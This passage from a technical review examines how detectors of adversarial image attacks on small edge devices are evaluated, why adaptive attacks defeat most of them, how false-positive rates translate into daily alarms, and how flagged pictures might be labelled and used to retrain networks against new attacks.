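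Most papers on detection do not report robust accuracy, the share of pictures on which a system is robust. A reader can estimate a lower limit for it from the published error rates:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + network's ordinary error rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20 percent, missed 19 percent of attacks and used a network with a 5 percent error rate. If those rates held for every attack within the stated budget, the system would be robust on at least 56 percent of pictures. The best classifier known in 2022 was robust on 10 percent at half that budget.

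Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied a robust accuracy of 81 percent at a budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59 percent. Feature squeezing implied 67 percent on ImageNet under a small L2 budget, compared with 54 percent for the best classifier. Another paper reported good detection of altered handwritten digits at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as altered. Most of the papers tested the detector against a few fixed attacks and concluded that it was robust in general.

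Passing the check proves little, because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) had already circumvented *The Odds are Odd*, one of the two detectors that passed.

The check also doesn't apply to a sticker on a cup, because researchers usually measure a sticker by the size of the connected area it covers, and this measure violates the triangle inequality. For example, one slightly larger sticker can't cover the same areas as two small stickers in opposite corners.

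### AdvScan under the same check

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan with budgets of up to 0.1, which is more than 16/255. On CIFAR-10, AdvScan missed seven attacks on one microcontroller and three on the other, out of 46,000 inputs each, and flagged no ordinary pictures. With so few detection errors, the result depends almost entirely on the network's own mistakes, and a 20-layer ResNet typically classifies about 91 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If AdvScan did equally well against every attack within 16/255, there would have to be a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of about 91 percent at 8/255.

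No known classifier comes close to full robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests networks with AutoAttack. Their average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 53.44 percent. The best network reached 75.28 percent, but it is far too large for a microcontroller. On ordinary pictures, the 98 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than standard networks of the same or a similar design.

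Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. People also misread many of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. The study found that more computing power and better synthetic training pictures still raise robust accuracy, but towards a ceiling below 100 percent.

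So either AdvScan could lead to a breakthrough in robust classification, or its detection rate would fall against the worst attacks within the same budget. The second is much more likely. Noise in the power measurements doesn't change this, because the theorem also covers systems whose answers are partly random. This doesn't contradict Paul and Zuzak's measurements, because the theorem applies to AdvScan only if its results hold for every attack within the budget. They tested only a few standard attacks and an adaptive attacker who could only make those attacks weaker.

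### Testing detectors with adaptive attacks

Researchers cannot try every attack, but they can come closest by designing an adaptive attack against the finished detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets the standard that a strong defence should resist both existing attacks and future attacks of the kind it claims to cover. If the designers change the defence after the test, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack.

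The same paper recommends scoring a system against the most successful attack on each picture. Suppose one attack fools a system on the first 50 of 100 pictures and another fools it on the other 50. The system withstands each attack on half the pictures, but an attacker who can choose between them can fool it on all 100.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. One worked by training the network to assign attacked pictures to an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of C&W attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. When they attacked the network and the detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture grew by only 10 percent. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against such attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

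The share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, and circumvented every one.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had optimised a quantity that did not reliably track whether the attack worked. Attacks on detectors often worked better when they imitated the internal activations of an ordinary picture from another class, as Gan and colleagues did when they attacked Ptolemy. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each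 defence needs its own attack. Passing one adaptive test therefore shows only that a detector resists the attacks its testers thought to try.

### A detector trained on adaptive attacks

Studies in 2026 still differed in whether they considered attackers who know about the defense. Sateesan and Dushku did not test TERMon against such attackers, while *GraphRectify* used them for its final evaluation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, went further and trained their detector on adaptive attacks.

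The method leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier. During training, PGD searches for pictures that fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and produce activations typical of the wrong class. The verifier learns to label these pictures correctly. In use, both networks process each picture, and the suspicion score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for the class the classifier chose. If the classifier labels a picture "pen" and the verifier gives "pen" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

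Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked both networks at once, with thresholds that flagged about 5.6 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. With PGD at 8/255, 57 percent of the attacked pictures fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Two other attacks with the same L∞ budget did no better than PGD, although the verifier had not been trained on them. This suggests that the verifier's detection extends to new algorithms when the kind of perturbation is familiar from training.

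The verifier often failed against a different kind of perturbation, one limited to an L2 length of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, 96 percent of the attacked pictures got past it, and on SVHN 95 percent did. Only 38 percent did on STL-10, which has larger pictures. Picture size may explain the difference. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on a full-size STL-10 picture, so the new attack exceeded anything in the verifier's training only on the smaller pictures.

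The PGD result also passes Tramèr's check. With the network's 7 percent error rate, it implies a robust accuracy of about 30 percent for perturbations of 4/255, well below the 79 percent that classifiers had reached by 2022. The verifier's modest figures are more believable than near-perfect ones. However, the device has to store and run a second network as large as its first.

### Attackers who do not know about the detector

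Defenders can reply that many attackers will never study the detector. The phishing attackers in NIST's example did not even compute gradients, and a detector that fails against an expert may still stop attackers like them.

But even attackers who don't know about the detector can be hard to detect. The extra-class detector that caught 98.5 percent of attacks on digits had to flag 40 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to catch 70 percent of attacks. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) did much better with CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text. Its detector averages three scores computed from CLIP's activations, and a separate linear classifier has to confirm each alarm. It caught 99.97 percent of successful PGD attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 ordinary pictures. These attacks ignored the detector and had a budget of 3/255, the same as the PGD attacks it was trained on.

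An attacker may learn how the detector works, since anyone can buy an edge device and examine it. Keeping the detector's parameters secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a similar detector and test attacks on it. Sateesan and Dushku suggest protecting TERMon's thresholds or deriving them from a secret key, but they have not tested this.

The device's behaviour can also show an attacker which inputs the detector flags. If a camera withholds its answer whenever it flags a picture, an attacker can keep changing the picture until the camera answers. If it answers as usual and records the flag silently, the attacker can't tell that the picture was flagged, but any wrong answer has already taken effect.

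This biases the retraining data. The device saves only the pictures it flags, so the network cannot be retrained on attacks that evade the detector. The labelled attack set will therefore consist mostly of attacks whose makers did not know about the detector.

### Ten attacks in a day of pictures

A camera that classifies one picture a second processes 86,400 pictures a day. Suppose ten of them are attacks. If a detector has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, then the expected numbers of flags are

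true flags = 10 × d

false flags = 86,390 × f

TERMon detects 16.1 percent of PGD attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.03 percent. At those rates, the camera would produce 1.6 true flags and about 890 false ones a day. Someone would have to check them all, and only about one in 550 would be an attack. AdvScan's threshold is meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent. At that rate, and with a detection rate of 99.98 percent, the camera would produce ten true flags and 0.9 false ones a day.

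The difference comes mainly from the false-positive rate. Even a detector that caught all ten attacks would produce as many false flags as true ones if it flagged one ordinary picture in 8,639. TERMon would still have an 83 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten, assuming it caught each independently. That could give the defender a first example of a new attack, but it would be hidden among hundreds of ordinary pictures.

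TERMon's two-of-three rule rarely catches isolated attacks and would still raise false alarms in about 28 windows a day. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that a four-of-six rule would raise one false alarm per 9.2 million classifications, or about one every 106 days at the same classification rate. It would catch their least visible harmful weight fault within twelve classifications 94 percent of the time, but a single attacked picture could trigger it only if three nearby classifications were falsely flagged.

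### Why a high AUC can mislead

The AUC doesn't show this problem because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. Only rates below about 0.01 percent would suit this camera, and they make up a ten-thousandth of that range. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1 percent and everything above would have an AUC of 0.99. To catch any attacks with it, the camera's owner would have to accept more than 860 false flags a day.

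Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their verifier against the L2 attack on SVHN and measured an AUC of 0.72. However, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of ordinary pictures, it flagged only 2.4 percent of attacked ones, so an attacked picture was less likely to be flagged than an ordinary one.

### What zero false positives can establish

A detector's false-positive rate may be above zero even if a test finds no false positives. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives in n independent ordinary pictures is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/n, so the true rate is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

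For AdvScan, the answer depends on how many of the 318,400 test inputs were ordinary. The detection rate in the abstract suggests about 68,000, but the totals for each dataset point to far fewer. Each microcontroller processed 46,000 CIFAR-10 inputs, which is exactly

10 classes × 100 × (1 + 9 × 5)

This would fit a test with 100 ordinary inputs per class, plus 100 attacks for each combination of the nine wrong classes and five attack types. The same pattern gives 46,000 inputs for the ten digits and 67,200 for twelve classes of spoken commands, matching the published totals. Paul and Zuzak do not describe this design, but if they used it, only 6,400 inputs were ordinary. The actual false-positive rate could then be as high as 0.047 percent, or about 40 false flags a day instead of 0.9.

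Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 ordinary pictures with no false positives. The three-class camera could process that many in 13 hours, but successive pictures of the same scene are not independent, so collecting enough different ones would take much longer.

Setting a threshold takes just as much data. Wan and Yang choose theirs from the ranked scores of ordinary pictures, so that the true false-positive rate has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding the target f. At 95 percent confidence, this takes about 3/f pictures, even if the threshold is the highest score. Their 50,000 calibration pictures could therefore support a target of 0.006 percent but not 0.001 percent. The guarantee holds only while the camera sees the same kind of pictures as during calibration.

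### Why published results differ so widely

The table applies several published results to the same day of 86,400 pictures and ten attacks. The false-positive rate for AdvScan is its intended rate. The verifier is from Vashagh and Razavi-Far and was tested on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attack | Aimed at the detector too? | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False flags a day | True flags a day |
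|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvScan | FGSM, PGD and C&W | No | 0.001% | 99.98% | 0.9 | 10 |
| VoteAlign | PGD, 3/255 | No | 0.027% | 99.97% | 23 | 10 |
| Feature squeezing | Eleven attacks | No | 1.28% | 62% | 1,106 | 6.2 |
| TERMon | PGD, 8/255 | No | 1.03% | 16.1% | 890 | 1.6 |
| TERMon | FGSM, 8/255 | No | 1.03% | 1.3% | 890 | 0.1 |
| Verifier | PGD, 8/255 | Yes | 1% | 21.5% | 864 | 2.2 |
| Verifier | C&W-style, L2 of 3.0 | Yes | 1% | 1.4% | 864 | 0.1 |

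The detectors' results differ partly because they measure different things. TERMon uses eight numbers, whereas VoteAlign uses 2,304 activations from three depths of a much larger network. VoteAlign was also trained on examples of PGD, while TERMon was trained only on ordinary pictures.

Attacks with the same name have different settings from paper to paper. Sateesan and Dushku ran PGD for ten steps at 8/255, Wan and Yang for forty steps at 3/255, and Paul and Zuzak at budgets up to about 26/255. A larger change to the picture may be easier to detect. The TERMon and VoteAlign figures include only attacked pictures that fooled the network, which are the ones a defender most needs to catch.

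Detection rates also depend on the threshold. Feature squeezing can catch 84.5 percent of attacks with a looser threshold, but it would then flag over 4,000 ordinary pictures a day.

A detector can also seem to work because ordinary and attacked inputs were recorded under different conditions. AdvScan is sensitive to temperature, and Paul and Zuzak do not say whether they recorded both kinds of input in the same session. If the chip was warmer during the attacks, AdvScan could have responded partly to the heat. Mixing ordinary and attacked inputs in random order would rule this out, and so would checking that AdvScan still accepts fresh ordinary inputs recorded at the end.

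## Finding out what a flagged input is and labelling it

A flagged picture may be an attack, a natural oddity such as a smear on the lens, the result of a hardware fault, or an ordinary picture flagged by mistake. If it is an attack, the network's makers may want to know which kind. To retrain the network, they also need the picture's correct class, which is the y in the loss L(θ, x, y). If the attack is a sticker on a cup, for example, a person or a program still has to identify the object as a cup after the sticker has been recognized as an attack.

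### Attack, fault, oddity or false alarm

Each cause needs a different response. A damaged chip needs new weights or a repair, and retraining on the pictures it got wrong would not help. An unusual but natural picture may need a new class or no action. Only attacked pictures belong in the labelled attack set.

Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, trained a classifier to label a network's activations as clean, attacked or faulty. In split computing, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. The classifier runs on the server. They tested it on a 50-layer ResNet with ImageNet pictures, and preferred a version in which the device compresses its activations to three channels. They report that this version had an F1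 score of 97.84 percent and needed 31.07 percent more computation than split computing without the classifier.

The detailed results are slightly worse. The three-channel version recognised 98.0 percent of attacked inputs, 96.7 percent of faulty ones and 95.6 percent of clean ones, for an F1 of about 96.8 percent. It labelled the other 4.4 percent of clean inputs as attacks and none as faulty. At that rate, a camera that classifies one picture a second would report about 3,800 false attacks a day.

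Faults were easy to recognise because they changed the activations so much. Their standard deviation was 0.11 for faulty inputs, 0.70 for clean ones and 0.74 for attacked ones. However, the simulated faults were severe, corrupting between 0.4 and 10 percent of a layer's outputs. The attacks also all used one method, which increased the overall size of the activations until the network's answer changed. An attacker who knew about the classifier would avoid leaving such an obvious trace.

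The classifier has no category for natural oddities, so it would have to label a picture taken through a smeared lens as clean, attacked or faulty. Some faults are also easier to find without the classifier. A device can run the network on a few stored pictures with known correct answers, and wrong answers would point to damaged weights. It can also run the flagged picture again, since a momentary fault will probably not recur, while an attacked picture will usually produce the same wrong answer.

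### Recognising the type of attack

In 2021, *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning* introduced DeClaW, which computes statistics from a network's internal features and uses them to identify the attack. On CIFAR-10, it distinguished attacks such as PGD and C&W with close to 93 percent accuracy.

A defender who can identify a known attack may not need to label the flagged picture. If the attack is PGD, the defender can run PGD on training pictures, whose classes they already know, and make as many labelled examples as they want. This does not work for an unknown attack, because the defender has no algorithm to run. An attack classifier trained only to distinguish PGD from C&W would also have to classify the unknown attack as one of those two.

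Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "none of these". *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the jamming of wireless sensors in factories. A microcontroller in each sensor runs a 1,362-weight network on measurements of the Wi-Fi signal and sends suspicious stretches, called windows, to a Jetson board in the same building. A larger classifier on the board chooses between normal traffic and three known kinds of jamming: constant, sweeping and pulsed.

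The board also computes three measures of how unfamiliar the window is: the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, and how much the classifier's answer changes after a generative model reconstructs the signal. If their average is too high, CITADEL reports an unknown attack. Bouferroum and colleagues set the thresholds without using any of the new attacks.

CITADEL was tested on 15 kinds of jamming that had been kept out of its training. On average, it labelled 97.1 percent of the windows as unknown, compared with 57.8 percent without the reconstruction. The hardest case was a constant signal with a new waveform, where CITADEL mistook a quarter of the windows for sweeping jamming. It also made the opposite mistake with sweeping jamming, which it had been trained on, labelling 16.9 percent of it as unknown.

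Bouferroum and colleagues report false alarms on 0.4 percent of normal windows. At four windows a second, each sensor would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms a day, though many would come from the same event because the windows overlap. Most first-stage false alarms came from people moving around the room, a natural oddity rather than an attack.

A jammer has to add enough radio energy to disturb the connection, and that energy shows up in the measurements. An attacked image can be almost identical to the original, so open-set recognition would probably work less well on attacked images than on jamming. CITADEL also puts all new attacks into one group, so an engineer would still have to work out whether two unknown windows came from the same attack.

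### Asking people or a larger model

A person looking at a slightly altered picture of a cup will still see a cup, because the alteration is too small to notice. People therefore rarely make the network's mistake, although they do misread some pictures with larger changes. They can also disagree about unaltered pictures. For example, "cup" and "pen" are both reasonable labels for a picture of a cup with a pen in it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises labelling systems that assume such pictures have a single true label.

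The main burden is the reviewer's time. If a reviewer needs five seconds per picture, checking TERMon's roughly 890 daily flags would take about 74 minutes per camera. At AdvScan's intended false-positive rate, it would take less than a minute.

Software can speed up labelling by suggesting a category for a person to confirm or correct, as the object detector does in *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026). For an attacked picture, the suggestion would often be the wrong category that the attacker wanted, and a hurried reviewer might accept it. Reviewers should probably label flagged pictures before seeing the network's answer.

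A larger model in the cloud could label thousands of pictures without a reviewer, but the device has to upload them and the server costs money. Size alone does not protect such a model from adversarial attacks. *UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) reports that DINOv2, a large image network, classifies 97.6 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but less than 1 percent under the C&W attack and under the larger of two PGD attacks.

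Those attacks probably targeted DINOv2 itself. A picture made to fool a small camera network may not fool a larger one, but attacks often transfer between networks. The risk is probably greatest if the makers trained the small network to imitate the larger one. An attacker who knows which model does the labelling can also design a picture to fool both.

*General Hazard Detection* (2026) combines the two sources by having people label the samples that the model finds hard and the model label the rest. For each sample the model labels, the system then finds the nearest group of human-labelled samples. If that group has the same label, the system keeps or raises its confidence in the model's label. Otherwise, it lowers it. This is a sensible check on ordinary mistakes, but an attack can give a picture of a cup nearly the same activations as a genuine pen. The picture would then lie close to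 the human-labelled pens, and the system would become more confident in the wrong label.

### Other frames, other sensors and user reports

A camera can also compare a flagged picture with the ones before and after it. If an attacker has altered one picture on its way to the network, and its neighbours all show a cup, "cup" is a good guess. Storing ten earlier pictures would take the three-class camera only about 120 KB at one byte per colour value. The method can fail when the attack is part of the scene, such as a sticker that appears in every frame, because the neighbouring pictures will often have the same wrong label.

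A different sensor or network may still recognise the object. In Chen and colleagues' road test, for example, the segmentation network could have labelled the stop sign that fooled the object detector. A second sensor costs money and uses power, and attackers can target it too, as they did with the patch against both of GuardAI's cameras.

Users can report attacks that the detector missed. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, expect a defender to receive attacked pictures and their correct labels from users, web crawlers and security departments. Users do not share the network's mistake if they can see both the object and the network's answer. However, there may be nobody watching a factory sensor, and a user who notices a mistake may not be able to send the exact picture that caused it. Reports will also be slow and few, and some may be deliberately misleading.

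### Cleaning the picture and classifying it again

UNICAD tries to find the cause and the correct class in one process, without a person. It stores typical examples of each class, called prototypes. On CIFAR-10 these were about 0.17 percent of the training pictures, or roughly 85 out of 50,000. For each new picture, it works through these steps:

1. It extracts the picture's features and finds the most similar prototype.
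2. If the similarity is normal, it gives the picture that prototype's class. If the similarity is more than a set number of standard deviations below average, it treats the picture as suspicious.
3. It passes a suspicious picture through a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses the picture and rebuilds it without the perturbation.
4. It compares the rebuilt picture with the prototypes. If the similarity is now normal, UNICAD records an attack and uses the new class. If it is still low, UNICAD creates a prototype for a new class.

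If the three-class camera used UNICAD, an attacked picture of a cup should look like a cup again after step 3. A picture of a cat should still match none of the prototypes, and would start a new class.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ordinary pictures and on FGSM attacks with budgets of 0.03 and 0.3, so PGD and C&W attacks were unknown to it. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each system classified correctly. "Denoiser alone" cleans every picture and then uses DINOv2. UNICAD can use VGG-16 instead of DINOv2. For the last row, the researchers left trucks out of the training data and counted how often UNICAD recognised them as new.

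| Pictures | DINOv2, no defence | Denoiser alone | UNICAD with DINOv2 | UNICAD with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 97.2 | 92.9 | 80.9 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 17.3 | 88.9 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| PGD, 0.3 | 0.7 | 92.7 | 82.3 | 72.6 |
| C&W | 0.8 | 93.7 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| Unseen class | 0 | – | 83.4 | 62.3 |

Cleaning every picture worked better than the full system on all the attacks, by 10 to 14 percentage points with DINOv2. The full system can recognise new classes, but this causes it to misclassify some pictures from familiar ones. If used for labelling, it would fail to give the correct class for about 18 to 24 percent of attacked pictures. It may assign some of these to new classes that do not exist, such as a class for cups with one kind of noise.

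The attacks may also have been weaker than they look. Without a defence, VGG-16 classified 0.05 percent of pictures correctly under PGD with a budget of 0.01, but 32 percent with a budget of 0.3. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so a properly run attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the denoiser.

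UNICAD is most likely to repeat the network's mistake when the denoiser leaves the attack in place. The denoiser learned to remove faint noise spread over the whole picture, and it may rebuild a sticker as faithfully as it rebuilds the cup. The same feature extractor then processes the rebuilt picture, and the attack may fool it again. VGG-16 and DINOv2 are also far too large for a microcontroller, so the camera would have to send its suspicious pictures to a server.

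### Experiments that start with the correct labels

Research on retraining usually avoids the labelling problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the labelled attack set for a new attack Aᵢ consists of

(Aᵢ(x), y), where (x, y) is in the training set

In these experiments, the retraining examples come from attacking training pictures whose labels are known. An attack changes the picture but not its correct label, so nobody has to label the result. Every example is a real attack, and each class has the same number of examples. But pictures flagged by a camera in the field come without labels, and most of them may be ordinary pictures. An attacker might also alter only pictures of cups, so the classes may be unbalanced.

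The defender in Dai and colleagues' work can run each new attack, so it also starts with known labels. Such experiments measure how well a network learns from a perfect labelled attack set, and their results are an upper limit on what a device can achieve when it has to collect its own.

### How wrong labels affect the next version

In *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong labels affect a system that classifies network traffic. They first trained it on normal traffic and common attacks. They then swapped some of the labels among three rare attacks and taught it those attacks from at most ten examples of each.

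The system performed fairly well until more than about 30 percent of the labels were wrong. With half of them wrong, its F1 score for the new attacks on one dataset was 35.34 percent. The version in this test gives each input the label of the most similar stored example, so a single wrong label can cause many wrong answers.

A filter raised the score to 87.03 percent, not far below the 93.44 percent the system reached with correct labels. The filter averages the features of all the examples with the same label, then recalculates the average from the half closest to it. After repeating this several times, it discards the examples that fit their own label's average poorly compared with the averages for other labels. The system then generates artificial examples to replace them. This slightly reduced its accuracy on the older classes. Two general-purpose methods for finding outliers often did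 worse than no filter.

A filter can work even when half the labels are wrong, because the correct examples can still be the largest group under each label and pull the average towards themselves. Suppose there are three new attacks with ten examples each, and five examples of each attack keep their correct label. The other five are split between the two other attacks, so two or three go to each. Of the ten examples now labelled as attack A, five really are A, and only two or three come from each of the others.

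Errors in the field may not be spread out like this. If a larger model mistakes every attacked cup for a pen, the filter would find a tight group of "pens" and keep it. Retraining would then teach the network to label attacked cups as pens, which is the mistake the attacker wanted. A labeller that makes occasional random mistakes can therefore be safer than a more accurate one that fails on the same pictures as the network.

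Mistaking why an input was flagged does less harm than giving it the wrong class. If the detector flags an ordinary picture of a cup and a reviewer labels it "cup", the picture is still good training data, even if it is wrongly recorded as an attack. Reviewing it takes some time, and the network learns little about attacks from it.

### Choosing which flags to review

Active learning is the study of which examples to label when labels take a lot of work to get. *DQS* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies, uses the term "query budget" for the number of examples that a person will label at a time. If the budget were 20 flags a day, a reviewer could check all of AdvScan's flags, since it would produce only about 11 a day at its intended false-positive rate. A reviewer who picked 20 of TERMon's flags at random each day would find one attack about every four weeks.

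The common rule of labelling the examples the network is least certain about works poorly for attacks such as PGD, which can raise the network's confidence. Reviewing the inputs with the highest suspicion scores first makes better use of the detector, but hundreds of nearly identical pictures of a single sticker could use up the labelling budget. It would be better to group similar pictures and review one or two from each group.

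*SAGE* (2025), a defence for network intrusion detection, compared several rules for selecting which examples to label. The best rule selects uncertain examples but also allows for unknown classes, so it uses fewer labels on examples that are hard but uninformative. With 1 percent of the available attack data labelled, the system performed nearly as well as it did with 10 to 50 percent. However, that data consisted of attacks, whereas a reviewer of TERMon's flags would mostly see ordinary pictures. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also shows that attackers can design harmful examples that such a rule will select.

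In *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), people check every flagged input and, to find what the detector misses, a random share p of the others. If p is 1 percent, each missed out-of-distribution (OOD) input they find counts as 100, to account for those nobody checked. ASAT uses these answers to retrain the detector's score and adjust its threshold. An earlier method, *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), uses people's answers to adjust the threshold. ASAT's labels record only whether an input is OOD, so the reviewer would have to add the class before anyone could retrain the classifier.

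When attacks are rare, a reviewer has to check many randomly chosen pictures to find one missed attack. At ten attacks a day, TERMon would miss about eight. A reviewer who checked 1 percent of the unflagged pictures would look at 855 a day and find a missed attack about once every 12 days, after roughly 10,000 checks.

ASAT also guarantees that the share of missed OOD inputs will stay below a chosen limit, as long as the kinds of OOD input stay the same. It starts by sending every input to a person and lowers the threshold only when it has enough evidence. For a limit of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula in Yamada and colleagues' paper requires at least 16,000 OOD examples. At ten a day, collecting them would take more than four years. The method suits devices that often receive OOD inputs, and a camera that is rarely attacked would have to do without the guarantee.

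### The privacy cost of uploading flags

A detector's false-positive rate also determines how many private pictures leave the device. With TERMon, a home camera would upload about 890 ordinary pictures a day, or 11 MB uncompressed. At AdvScan's intended rate, it would upload about one a day. The pictures could show people, documents or rooms, and strangers might have to look at them.

*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) gives privacy as a reason to adapt a network to new attacks without its original training data. Flagged pictures are harder to do without, because a reviewer has to see a picture to label it. Cropping the picture to the object would hide the background, but might also remove the part that the attacker altered. Sending only the network's activations would hide the picture from a human reviewer, who then could not label it. A program could label the activations instead, but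 it might be fooled in the same way as the network.

The device can keep more of the work local, as CITADEL does with its board in the same building. A camera's owner could label its flagged pictures on a phone, and would usually know better than a stranger what was in front of the camera. The owner would have to do the labelling, though, and the makers would not see the attack. Unless the owner agreed to share the pictures or the retrained weights, other people's cameras would remain vulnerable to the same sticker.

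## Retraining on new attacks without losing old defences

A network's makers may have a labelled attack set without knowing how the attacker made the pictures. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) therefore separate two tasks in *Position*. In "continual adaptive robustness", the defender learns, perhaps from a research paper or the company's security team, how each new attack changes inputs, and can run the attack on training pictures. In "adversarial resilience", the defender has only the attacked inputs that reached the deployed network. The makers of a camera that saves flagged pictures face the second task, which is much harder.

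### Why learning captured examples may not stop the attack

Attacks such as FGSM compute their perturbations from the gradient at the network's current weights. Retraining changes the weights, and this usually changes which perturbations fool the network. The network may therefore learn to classify every captured image correctly and still fail when the attacker runs the same method again.

In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) added 50,000 attacked pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training pictures and retrained a VGG-16 network on them all. They tested the retrained network on other attacked pictures made for the old weights, then made new attacks against the retrained network. One of the attacks, GAP, adds the same pattern to every picture.

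| Attack | Fooled before retraining | Correct on pictures made for the old weights | Fooled when attacked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| C&W | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |
| GAP | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |

Retraining did nothing to stop DeepFool and C&W, because both could use the gradients of the new network. It worked much better against GAP's fixed pattern, where even 9,000 attacked pictures cut the attack's success rate to 26 percent. A printed sticker is also a fixed pattern, so captured pictures could help the three-class camera recognise cups carrying it. They may not help against the next sticker, which the attacker can design for the new weights. Thakur and colleagues tested GAP as a black-box attack, so their result does not cover that case.

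*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) similarly reports that retraining stopped about 90 percent of known adversarial examples, but that new ones were easy to make.

Training on a fixed set of attacks can be worse than no defence. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained small networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could alter six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours. They trained one network on the ordinary data plus ten PGD copies of it, made in advance against an undefended network. At the largest attack budget, a new PGD attack changed 93.6 percent of this network's correct answers to wrong ones. The rate was 18.6 percent for a network trained only on ordinary data and 3.3 percent for one trained on new attacks at every step.

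One possible explanation is that, with only two classes, PGD pushes most inputs from one class in roughly the same direction and most from the other class in the opposite direction. The network can then learn to identify the class from the direction of the push, so a new attack can fool it by pushing inputs the other way.

A field device also lacks the original version of each attacked picture. Many defences train a network to give similar outputs for a picture before and after an attack, which requires both versions. Dai, Xiang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the original with a generative model, but an attacker could target that model too. They also point out that training on attacked pictures usually takes many examples, while a defender wants to respond after seeing only a few.

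### Continual Adversarial Defense

Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as its weights change to fit new data. A network retrained to resist a new attack may become vulnerable to an older one. Wang and colleagues designed Continual Adversarial Defense (CAD) to learn to resist new attacks from a few captured examples without losing its defences against old ones.

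CAD leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second one, the defence model, to classify attacked pictures. In the first stage, the defender knows one attack, PGD, and runs it on the whole training set. In each later stage, CAD receives labelled examples of a new attack, ten for each picture class, or 100 for CIFAR-10.

The defence model gets a new set of output classes for each new attack. If there are N ordinary classes, numbered from 0, and this is new attack number i, a picture with correct class y gets the label

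yᵢ = y + N × i

For the three-class camera, a blank page could be class 0, a cup class 1 and a pen class 2. A cup under the first new attack would be class 1 + 3 = 4, and a cup under the second would be class 7. To get the final answer, CAD divides the predicted class number by N (here 3) and keeps the remainder. Classes 1, 4 and 7 all leave a remainder of 1, so they all mean "cup". The defence model can therefore learn what a cup looks like under each attack as a separate class.

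Before each update, CAD discards examples that the defence model already classifies correctly. It then freezes all layers except the last and trains the new outputs for four passes through the data. Freezing the earlier layers preserves the features they already extract but prevents them from learning new kinds.

With only ten examples per class, the new outputs could easily overfit by learning peculiarities that other attacked pictures don't share. In the first stage, CAD therefore adds "virtual" classes for all the attacks expected later, which makes 80 for ten classes and eight attacks. It blends the partly processed activations of two pictures from different classes and trains the defence model to assign the blend to a virtual class. This packs the real classes more tightly and leaves room between them. The virtual classes later provide the starting weights for the new outputs, so the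 makers have to decide in advance how many attacks to allow for.

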